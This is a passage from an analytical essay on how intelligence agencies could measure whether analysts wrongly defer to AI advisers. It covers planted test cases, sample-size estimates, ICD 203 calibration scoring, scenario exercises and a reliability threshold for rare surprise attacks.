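An agency needs cases with known answers to measure the adoption and resistance rates themselves, and it could mix these cases into ordinary work. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. The agency could use closed cases whose outcomes are secret, events too recent to be in the model's training data, or invented problems with a definite solution. It would have to remove these cases before they reached a commander. It should also tell analysts the answers afterwards, since people may not learn to distrust a bad adviser without feedback.

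To estimate a resistance rate of around 65% to within 10 points, an agency would need about 90 cases in which the analyst was right and the model wrong. Such cases made up 6.5% of decisions in the dermatology trial, and at that rate the agency would need nearly 1,400 decisions to collect 90 of them. It could collect them faster by planting wrong answers, but it would still have to let the model answer naturally to estimate q, because the agency itself sets the number of planted errors.

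The agency should keep separate figures for each type of task, since an average could hide the failures in judging intentions in the earlier example. It should also do so for each version of the model, because an update can bring new errors. Tests should include attempts at deception and both leading and neutral questions. The agency could give the model the same evidence twice, with a prompt that hints first at an attack and then at a bluff, and see whether its conclusion changes.

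American agencies can use an existing standard, ICD 203, to score real forecasts. It requires analysts to express likelihood in standard terms, each with a numerical range. "Very likely", for example, means 80% to 95%. An agency could collect all the assisted judgments that called an event very likely and count how many of the events happened. If only 60 out of 100 did, the analysts were overconfident. The agency could then do the same for unaided judgments and compare the two. A fair comparison would require assigning the assistant at random, because analysts might otherwise use it mainly on harder questions.

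McMahon suggests a less demanding exercise for finding problems that no data can yet reveal. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis, and another would work out how the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure. The exercise can't estimate q, but it could suggest which cases to test.

Some events are too rare for any of these methods. An agency may face one surprise attack in a generation, so it will never have enough cases to learn how often a model is right about them. It can still calculate how reliable the model would have to be for its advice to do more good than harm. If abandoning a correct warning did twenty times as much harm as correcting an error prevented, and analysts responded to advice as the physicians did, the model would have to be right in more than 92% of its disagreements with them. An agency without evidence of such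 reliability should not let the model's answer replace an analyst's warning, but it can pass on both and tell the commander that they disagree.
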